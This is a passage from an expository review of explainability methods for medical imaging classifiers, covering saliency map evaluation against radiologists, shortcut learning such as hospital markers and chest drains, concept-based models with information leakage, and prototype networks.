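A deletion test would catch the flipped map, because removing patches from the healthy lung would barely lower the score. For the film with a drain beside the collapsed lung, the test would not show which of the two the classifier used, because deleting a highlight that covers both lowers the score either way. Finding out requires a direct experiment in which only the drain is removed. The impossibility theorem gives a general reason not to expect attributions from methods such as SHAP to replace that experiment.

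Passing these tests also doesn't make a heat map helpful to a clinician, since a map that correctly highlights the drain could do well on all of them. A manufacturer who tells a regulator that its heat maps "passed sanity checks" has shown only that the maps are not just tracing edges in the image. Deletion results would be better evidence if the test were repeated with several fillers and each result were compared with that of a random ranking. The regulator should ask to see the results for the fillers with which the maps did badly.

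## Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' markings and with the model's errors

A deletion test requires access to the model, but anyone with a radiologist's outline of the abnormality can check whether a heat map falls on it. Clinicians do this informally when they judge whether a map highlights the right place. Studies can measure how well maps match the outlines and whether a plausible map indicates a correct output. They offer much weaker evidence on whether the map is faithful to the model's computation.

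### Scoring a map against an outline

Let $S$ be the map's brightness at each pixel, $\Omega$ the whole image and $M$ the mask, which is the area inside the radiologist's outline. The mask covers a fraction $p$ of the image. Some measures use the whole map, while others use only its brightest pixel or a highlighted region $H$, which contains every pixel above a brightness cutoff and covers a fraction $q$ of the image.

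| Measure | Definition | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (the "pointing game") | How often the map's brightest pixel lies in $M$ | $p$ |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | $\dfrac{\text{area}(H\cap M)}{\text{area}(H\cup M)}$ | about $\dfrac{pq}{p+q-pq}$ |
| Share of attribution inside the mask | $\dfrac{\sum_{M} S}{\sum_{\Omega} S}$ | $p$ |

Suppose a pneumothorax covers 4% of a film and the map highlights 10% of it. A randomly placed peak would fall inside the mask 4% of the time, and a uniform map would have 4% of its attribution there. A randomly placed highlight would have an overlap of about 0.03. Even a highlight that covered the whole pneumothorax would score only $0.04/0.10 = 0.4$, because the rest of the highlight would lie in the surrounding lung.

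When a saliency map is scored by the share of its saliency that falls inside the radiologist's mask, large abnormalities get better scores than small ones even if the map contains no information. Dividing that share by $p$, the fraction of the image the mask covers, corrects for this, since a uniform map then scores 1 whatever the size of the mask.

### Maps against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared seven widely used saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions often diagnosed from chest X-rays. The maps consistently located abnormalities less well than the radiologists did, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that this held for every diagnostic model the researchers used, and quotes Pranav Rajpurkar,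 one of the study's leaders, as concluding that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions."

The team suspected that the maps' low resolution was part of the problem. The methods produced grids of about 14 by 14 cells. Software then stretched these grids over films about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels across. The rim of air in a small pneumothorax can be much narrower than that.

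The study's outlines, released as a dataset called CheXlocalize, let later researchers score saliency maps and radiologists on the same scale. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A separate group marked the most representative point of each finding, and a point inside the outline counts as a hit. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 of these findings in November 2026. The radiologists scored a hit 88.8% of the time, while the peak of the Grad-CAM map did so 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer.

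The hit rate depends on the network as well as the mapping method. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an average hit rate of 37.6% for Grad-CAM with another convolutional network on the same dataset. Grad-CAM may also be a poor method for transformers. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well on how much the transformer's attributions were concentrated on the chest, but Grad-CAM agreed with neither.

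The type of finding made an even larger difference. For Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, the peak fell inside the radiologist's box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening at another. The heart result is probably less impressive than it looks, because the heart is large and always in about the same place, whereas pleural thickening is usually a narrow strip at the edge of the lung. The transformer's peak never fell inside a box marking a pneumothorax at the hospital that supplied its training films.

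### Can a map reveal a wrong flag?

A map that misses the radiologist's outline might still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. Hospitals don't have outlines or confirmed diagnoses when they make a decision, so software would have to compute this warning sign from the film alone. Chapagai and colleagues tested one such sign on a large scale.

They trained both networks on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, whose labels came from text mining of radiology reports. They tested the networks on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Groups of three to five radiologists had agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels. Counting each pairing of a film with a finding as one decision gave 303,768 decisions per network.

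Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the network and hospital, so a sign that picked out even some of these errors would have been useful.

The sign they tested was how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest, which they call anatomical enrichment. Software outlined the lungs and heart on each film and drew a slightly larger region $R$ around them. Enrichment is the share of attribution inside that region divided by the region's share of the film:

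$$E = \frac{\sum_{R} S \,/\, \sum_{\Omega} S}{\text{area}(R)\,/\,\text{area}(\Omega)}$$

A uniform map has $E = 1$. A map concentrated on the lungs would score above 1, and one concentrated on a marker in the corner of the film would score well below 1.

The rival sign was the model's own confidence, measured by how far its score $s$ lay from the decision threshold $t$:

$$m = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

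The model flags a film when $m$ is positive, and a larger $m$ means a more confident flag. The researchers also measured how much the score changed when they mirrored the film left to right, because an unstable score might be a warning too.

AUROC can also measure how well each sign separates correct flags from wrong ones, instead of diseased patients from healthy ones. The last column of the table shows how adding enrichment changed the AUROC of a detector that already combined the confidence measure with the mirror test. The researchers fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated it on the other half and at the other hospitals.

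| Hospital | Network | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

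The networks' confidence was a modest guide to errors in every row. Enrichment was close to useless in five of the six, and adding it to the detector barely helped. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any of the hospitals. Both networks' maps passed the randomization test, so enrichment's poor performance isn't due to the maps being unrelated to the networks. When the researchers randomized only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

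This is probably because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in the network's features, and that evidence is usually in the chest too. The convolutional network's map only distributes the network's score across the film, so only the highlight's location could have revealed an error, and by this measure it rarely did.

### Why the relation changed direction

The convolutional network's result in Hanoi is an apparent exception because enrichment alone reached 0.618, but adding enrichment also reduced performance the most there. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector rated them as less reliable. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, but the detector still rated them as less reliable.

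LIME and SHAP showed the same change between NIH and Hanoi, so Grad-CAM alone was not responsible. The transformer showed no clear reversal.

Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. At NIH, the convolutional network's maps for enlarged hearts had a median enrichment of 1.94, against 1.44 for infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung. If a hospital's heart flags are usually right and its infiltration flags usually wrong, enrichment will seem to predict correctness even if it can't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding. Chapagai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they analyzed each finding separately, the median score for how well enrichment separated right from wrong flags was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

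A hospital could try to solve the problem by refitting the detector on its own labeled cases. When the researchers tried this, it did not improve the detection of wrong flags. It did help somewhat with detecting findings the networks had missed, raising the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four comparisons outside NIH. A more concentrated map was the useful sign of a missed finding, and suggested that strong evidence had fallen just short of the threshold.

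The hospital would probably benefit more from labeled local cases if it used them to reset the thresholds. With thresholds chosen at NIH, the convolutional network caught 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but fewer than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford films well. A hospital can discover this problem without heat maps. The network's confidence was also more useful than enrichment for deciding which flags to keep. In Hanoi, 57% of the network's flags were false. Keeping the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

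These results are strong evidence against one safeguard, but enrichment is a crude summary of a map. A chest drain lies almost entirely inside region $R$, so a map that highlighted the drain would score as well as one that highlighted the air. A radiologist might notice the difference, but the study didn't have radiologists read the maps. Some of the NIH "errors" may have been real findings that the text mining missed, though this can't explain the results at Stanford or in Hanoi. Only 16 films at Stanford and 18 in Hanoi had a pneumothorax, too few to conclude much about that condition.

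### Dense breasts and the mix of cases

The mix of cases can also make a mapping method look unfair to a group of patients. Dense breast tissue can hide tumors on a mammogram because both often appear white. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts*, Jaheen (2026) asked whether heat maps also locate cancers less accurately in dense breasts. If so, the patients whose images are hardest to read would get the worst explanations.

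Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions and compared their saliency maps with radiologists' outlines on 1,345 mammogram views containing cancer. The maps came from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blurs one small window at a time and records how far the score falls. A peak within 5 mm of the outlined lesion counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of cancers in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. Chance did not explain the gap, because a randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. But calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and only 32% in non-dense ones, and maps of calcifications scored much worse than maps of solid lumps.

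To correct for lesion size, Jaheen also measured how much more attribution per pixel the lesion received than the rest of the breast. If $a$ is the lesion's share of the attribution and $p$ its share of the breast area, the score is essentially

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{a/p}{(1-a)/(1-p)}$$

A uniform map scores 0, and the score rises by one bit each time the ratio doubles. The median lesion covered 1.3% of the breast. If a lesion that size received 5% of the attribution, the ratio would be about 4 (5% divided by 1.3%) and the score about 2 bits.

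These were the gaps between dense and non-dense breasts, before and after a regression adjusted for lesion type and size, breast size and several other differences between the cases. A negative number means the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Gap before adjustment (bits) | Gap after adjustment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
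| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only the occlusion gap remained statistically significant. It came mostly from one of the three types of network. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, the gap shrank to −0.24 and was no longer significant. On the simpler hit rate, Grad-CAM's gap fell from 14 to about 8 hits per 100 cancers and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

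The maps may still be unfair. Patients with dense breasts received worse maps, whatever the cause. Dense tissue may hide lumps more than it hides calcifications. If so, density affects which cancers radiologists find and outline, and adjusting for lesion type removes part of density's effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density could not have caused, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits, more than half of the original. The dataset also contains only lesions that a radiologist had found, so it can't show how maps behave when dense tissue hides a cancer completely.

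Jaheen's most useful addition was a test of whether the networks relied on the lesion at all. Software filled in the lesion with the texture of the surrounding tissue and measured how far the score fell, then subtracted the average fall when regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast were filled in instead. This difference was smaller in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the network was relying on something else. Such maps would get low localization scores even though the classifier was at fault.

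### Seven radiologists judge the maps

Outlines also capture only part of what radiologists think of a map. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) combined outlines with comments and ratings in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases that can be visible on MRI. Their network classified scans as healthy or affected with about 95% accuracy and produced maps by combining features from the whole image with features from small patches.

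A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle on only five scans. On average, 30% of the map's attribution fell inside these outlines (range 6% to 80%). Seven other radiologists, with one to nine years of experience, then outlined the same five scans and commented on the maps.

The score depended heavily on who drew the outline. The map that scored 80% against the senior radiologist's outline scored 84% against one colleague's, 2% against another's and 0% against a third's. Between 48% and 97% of each of the seven radiologists' outlines lay inside the senior radiologist's, so they matched it much better than the maps did. But a study that used only one of the seven could have reported 0% or 84% for that scan, depending on which radiologist it used.

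The radiologists' comments suggest that the spread arose partly because they disagreed about what the highlighting meant. One complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest," and another expected the highlighting to be more symmetrical. Others read a map as marking the healthy part of the muscle and found it helpful because the diseased part then stood out. Comparing a map with an outline of disease assumes that highlights mark disease, which is not how all of these radiologists read them.

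None of the seven radiologists agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Despite the model's accuracy, five said they distrusted it and the other two tended to distrust it. Their suspicion of the maps was reasonable, because in a deletion test, blurring the most highlighted regions first lowered the model's confidence hardly more than blurring the least highlighted ones first. Distrusting the model because of its maps is harder to justify, since a poor explanation can accompany a correct diagnosis. Seven radiologists and five scans are too few to show how common these reactions would be.

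### How closely experts agree with each other

If experts disagree about whether an abnormality is present or where it is, no saliency map can match all of them. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, provide the largest body of evidence on this disagreement for chest X-rays. They asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to describe their reasoning aloud while using a cursor to trace the areas they were looking at. They measured agreement on the findings using 22,712 X-rays that more than one person had read.

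Their measure was Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that readers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, 0.90 for fluid around the lung and 0.89 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.44 for lung opacity, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for a catch-all category of other abnormalities of the lung's lining. Vague definitions seem to lower agreement more than rarity does, since fractures were rare but reached 0.70.

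Agreement on location was more uniform. The areas that two readers traced on the same film had a mean overlap of 0.60. For pneumothorax the median was also 0.60, so although readers almost always agreed that it was present, they traced the area no more consistently than for other findings. Fully trained radiologists agreed with one another about the findings more often than junior residents did, but slightly less about where to look. Because the tracings record a reader's attention and not the borders of a lesion, 0.60 is only a rough guide to how well two outlines of a lesion would match.

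The saliency maps' 57.5% hit rate at Stanford should be compared with the radiologists' 88.8%, not with 100%. The gap is still too large to be explained by disagreement between experts. A low score for pneumonia is harder to interpret, because experts may not agree that there is anything to outline.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that diagnoses skin lesions and names the visual signs behind each diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the system's signs and those that clinicians chose for the same lesion averaged 0.27, compared with 0.28 between one clinician and another.

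### What a match is evidence of

A match between a saliency map and an expert's outline is direct evidence of plausibility, because the outline shows where an expert would expect the highlight to be. It is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that an unfaithful map would have missed the outline. A program that marked the middle of the heart on every film would find most enlarged hearts without using any model, so a match there is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than a match on a small nodule in an unusual place. Jaheen cites a study in which a map of typical lesion locations scored higher than the maps of trained classifiers.

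Some of the chest X-ray results suggest that the saliency maps are faithful. At Stanford, the peaks of the convolutional network's maps hit 69% of the findings it had correctly flagged, but only 54% of all outlined findings. One would expect this if the network based its correct flags on the disease and the maps reflected that. The transformer showed the opposite pattern, with 15% for correctly flagged findings and 37% overall.

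When a saliency map misses the radiologist's outline, the result is just as ambiguous, because either the map is wrong or the model relied on something outside the outline. The outline can't show which, since it records what an expert knows about the patient, not what the classifier used. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues credit this point to Jin and colleagues.

For example, Wienholt and colleagues' own model divides each film into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately and averages the results, so a map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The model classified films as well as an ordinary network with the same components, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908, yet on average its maps peaked inside the radiologists' outlines only 48.5% of the time. Some of the misses may come from the coarse patches, or from smoothing the maps over shifted copies of the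 film. But if the patch with the most influence lies outside the outline, a faithful map will peak outside it too.

A manufacturer that reports a hit rate could therefore report the result of Jaheen's lesion test alongside it. If the hit rate is high but filling in the lesion barely changes the model's score, the maps may not show what the model relies on. A low hit rate with a sharp fall in the score suggests that the maps are inaccurate and the classifier may be sound.

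## The gap between what models learn and what clinicians recognize

If a saliency map is faithful but highlights an area outside the radiologist's outline, the model is using something the radiologist would not have marked. That could be a shortcut, such as a marker on the film, or a real sign of disease that clinicians can't see or have no name for. A hospital would want to get rid of a shortcut but might want to keep a real sign of disease, and the highlight doesn't show which one the model is using.

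### A network that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share of X-rays labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

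The network could have achieved much of its 0.931 AUROC without using any information from the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia films in the pooled collection came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other films came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film gave an AUROC of 0.861. When the network was tested on each hospital's films separately, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, its AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

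Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
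| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital a film came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on films from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on films from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

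A separate network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH films. Its heat maps often highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A faithful heat map of these regions would cover most of the film, including the lungs, and a clinician could easily mistake it for a map of disease.

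Chest drains are a different kind of shortcut because doctors everywhere use them. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that relies on common medical practice may do well at a new hospital and still be of little clinical use. Kina and Petersen had to separate the films by drain and disease to expose their classifier's reliance on drains. An ordinary test at a second hospital might not have revealed it.

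### How researchers caught a COVID shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained classifiers on COVID-positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, taking their positive X-rays mostly from figures in scientific papers and their negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

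Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make negative films resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed how opaque the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

To confirm that the classifiers used these features, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. The marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, the other marker lowered them, and both had larger effects than swapped random patches of the same size.

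This is one of the better cases for heat maps, since they suggested features that an experiment then confirmed. But the shortcuts were visible, and the researchers had good reason to look for them because they knew that the two sources differed and that the networks had failed elsewhere. They also warn that an outside test can't rule out shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and if either was related to COVID-19 in both, it would have inflated the outside result too.

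*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data instead of the finished model. The researchers built classifiers that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested whether these classifiers could separate COVID-positive films from negative ones. The classifiers could do so in one popular public dataset, but not in three curated by medical professionals. This method doesn't require explaining the model, but it can find only properties for which someone has built a detector.

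### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Adebayo, who had led the 2018 sanity checks, tested this directly with Muelly and colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They built the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. In one task, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training film from a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to films from other classes switched the answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened no more than 10% of the time.

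When a film carried the tag, the flawed network's maps resembled the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. On the hand films, the similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But the normal network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although the tag hardly affected that network, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded that a sound model relied on the tag. On films without the tag, the maps showed no sign of the shortcut. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

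The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The only group to give the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint was the one that received both the warning and an explanation based on named concepts, with a median of 2.

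Without the warning, the median for the flawed model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. With two of them, SmoothGrad maps and the concept method, the median for a sound model stayed at 4. Those two may have given people some useful doubt about the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) goes further, proposing a score for comparing all types of explanation and concluding that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

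The COVID study and this one are compatible. Heat maps can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. Researchers now routinely test whether pneumothorax classifiers rely on chest drains because radiologists thought of that shortcut, but heat maps won't necessarily lead radiologists to think of the next one.

### Signals that clinicians cannot see

Radiologists have generally assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

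The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using and mostly failed. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the diseases on a patient's film gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the networks that used the images. Removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the film worked almost as well as the whole. The networks also kept much of their performance on films filtered so heavily that a person could see no anatomy. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

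Other kinds of images may give different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known differences between the patient groups. A signal that seems mysterious may therefore be an ordinary shortcut nobody has identified.

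Gichoya and colleagues' results show that information about race is available to a disease classifier, but not that the classifier uses it. A hospital can look for harm by comparing error rates between groups, but it can't rely on a radiologist to spot the cause on a heat map.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues found a similar gap in breast cancer screening (*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, 2022). They removed fine detail from mammograms by blurring them to nine different degrees, and compared how this affected ten radiologists and a set of neural networks on 720 exams. Blurring made both worse at detecting calcifications. It also made the networks worse at detecting soft tissue lesions, such as masses, but hardly affected the radiologists, because the networks were using fine detail in these lesions that the radiologists ignored.

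Seven radiologists also marked the most suspicious areas on 120 exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas worsened the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the entire image, so much of the detail the networks used was in tissue the radiologists had not marked as suspicious. The study had only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

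### Valid signals without a clinical explanation

A feature like this could still be a valid sign of cancer. Radiologists themselves seem to respond to signs they can't point to. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* describes tests of radiologists' overall impression, or "gist", of mammograms taken years before there was any visible cancer to outline. Filtering out the coarsest structure improved their ability to pick out the women who later developed cancer by 0.646 in d′, a measure of how many standard deviations separate the impressions made by two groups of images.

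Researchers can validate such a feature without having a name for it. They can check whether it predicts cancer at new hospitals and in later years, and whether it still does so among patients matched for age, breast density and scanner. Medicine has accepted some treatments on similar terms, including aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

But a bad feature can look just as subtle. The hospital signal that Zech and colleagues found was also spread over the whole film, and it also predicted disease on new films from the same hospitals. When Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred mammograms, those networks separated malignant from nonmalignant soft tissue cases about as well as the originals. This suggests that the original networks used fine detail because it was convenient rather than because it held new diagnostic information. A radiologist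 also can't check an unnamed feature on the patient at hand or notice that a new scanner has destroyed it.

If a regulator required a clinical reason for every output, it would have to reject valid features that clinicians have no name for, or the manufacturer might offer a familiar rationale that doesn't describe what the model used. It would be more honest for the manufacturer to say that the score depends on fine texture with no known clinical meaning, and to report how well the score has predicted cancer in similar patients. That explains why someone might rely on the score, but it is not the kind of reasoning a radiologist gives.

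### Testing for a named concept

Several methods try to describe a model in clinicians' vocabulary. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks whether a finished model's score depends on a concept that the user chooses. For chest drains it works like this:

1. The user collects films with drains and a random set of other films.
2. Software runs both sets through the network and records the activity $h(x)$ at one layer.
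3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary, $v$, is the concept activation vector for "drain".
4. For each film of a chosen class, such as pneumothorax, it calculates whether the class score $g$ would rise if the activity moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla g\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the fraction of those films for which $S(x)$ is positive. The software repeats the procedure with other random sets to check that the result isn't due to chance.

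If the score is 0.9, moving toward "drain" raises the pneumothorax score on 90 of 100 films. This is a global explanation, which a single heat map can't give. However, the 0.9 reflects only the direction of the effect, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. The choice of examples also matters, because if most of the films with drains also show a pneumothorax, $v$ may partly represent the disease.

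Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and that it gave fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it struggled to detect the blur. When they tested only genuine clinical concepts, they could not distinguish the flawed network's results from the normal network's. TCAV can show whether a model relies on drains, but only if someone tests for that concept.

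### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses clinicians' vocabulary in its calculation. One part of the network, the encoder, scores the image for named concepts, such as "pleural line visible". A second part, the head, computes the diagnosis from these scores alone. A clinician can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see the diagnosis change.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe. In independent training, the head learns from the experts' concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished encoder. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

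$$\lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{diagnosis}}$$

where each $L$ measures errors and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small $\lambda$, the network can improve its diagnoses by storing extra information in the concept scores. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose the concept is "visible line along the chest wall", and a radiologist has marked it as present on 100 films. On 50 of them the line is the edge of a collapsed lung, and the patient has a drain. On the other 50 it is a fold of skin, and there is no drain. The encoder gives the concept a score of 0.64 if it detects a drain and 0.61 if it doesn't. The head then computes the probability of a pneumothorax from the concept score $c$:

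$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-200(c - 0.625)}}$$

| Films | Radiologist's label for the line | Concept score | Output | Output after a clinician sets the concept to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a pneumothorax and a drain | Present | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50 with a skin fold and no drain | Present | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the concept scores are correct on every film, and so are the diagnoses. But a clinician who reads "line: 61%" on one film and "line: 64%" on another would see the same finding twice, while the difference of 0.03 gives the head information about whether there is a drain, not about the line.

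The radiologist's label is the same for all 100 films, so it carries 0 bits of information about whether a film shows a pneumothorax, whereas the concept score carries 1 bit because it separates the two halves perfectly. That extra bit is leakage, which Parisini and colleagues define as information about the diagnosis (or about other concepts) beyond what the true label contains. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that users can't read a leaky score as the probability that the concept is present.

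As the last column shows, a clinician who correctly confirms that the line is there overwrites the hidden signal and turns 50 correct negatives into false alarms. Parisini and colleagues give a similar example with biopsies. In a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a tissue sample, the score for tumor grade may also contain hidden signs that the cancer has spread. If a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

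In a small artificial task by Parisini and colleagues, a model had to answer yes if either of two concepts was present. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than the concept itself. Leakage disappears if the head learns from the true labels and the software rounds every concept score to 0 or 1. But the rounded model would then give the same output for all 100 films in the example and be wrong on half.

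### An argument for leakage

Because of that loss of accuracy, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage to be useful. Experts can rarely list every concept a diagnosis needs. The evidence comes from bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while another model, whose head also received 500 unnamed values, reached 73.3%.

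The second model predicted the named concepts about as well as the first (AUROC 0.937 against 0.939) and responded better to corrections, because its training included an extra penalty for wrong answers given when all the named concepts had their true values. The penalty encourages the head to use the named concepts where they help and to keep other information separate, so that a correction doesn't erase that information. For a typical species, about four of the model's five most heavily weighted inputs were the same as in the model without leakage.

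Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than a similar one from an inaccurate model. This is convincing for bird species, but in medicine the 500 unnamed values could encode the drain while the named concepts still looked sensible. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem with neural networks and does not try to address it.

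A manufacturer could at least measure how much the named concepts leave out. It could take patients with identical concept labels, set the model's concepts to those labels, and see how much the outputs still differ. The concepts the clinician reads account for nearly all of the model's calculation if the outputs hardly differ, but only a minor part if they differ a lot.

### Prototypes

Parisini and colleagues mention prototype networks as another partly interpretable design. These networks explain a prediction by comparing the new case with earlier ones. A prototype network for mammography stores small patches from training images, such as the spiky edge of a known cancer. It compares each part of a new mammogram with each stored patch, multiplies the best similarity scores by fixed weights and adds them up. The radiologist sees the matching patches side by side.

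Comparing image patches resembles how radiologists learn, and the comparison is part of the network's calculation. But the network measures similarity using its own internal features, so two patches may match because of fine texture that a radiologist ignores, while the radiologist assumes they match because of the spiky edge. Smoothing the edge and checking whether the similarity falls could test this.

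### Naming features after training

Bottlenecks need experts to list the concepts in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead look for concepts in a trained model's activity, a method that researchers also use on general language models. The autoencoder turns the activity $h$ into a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 z + b_2$$

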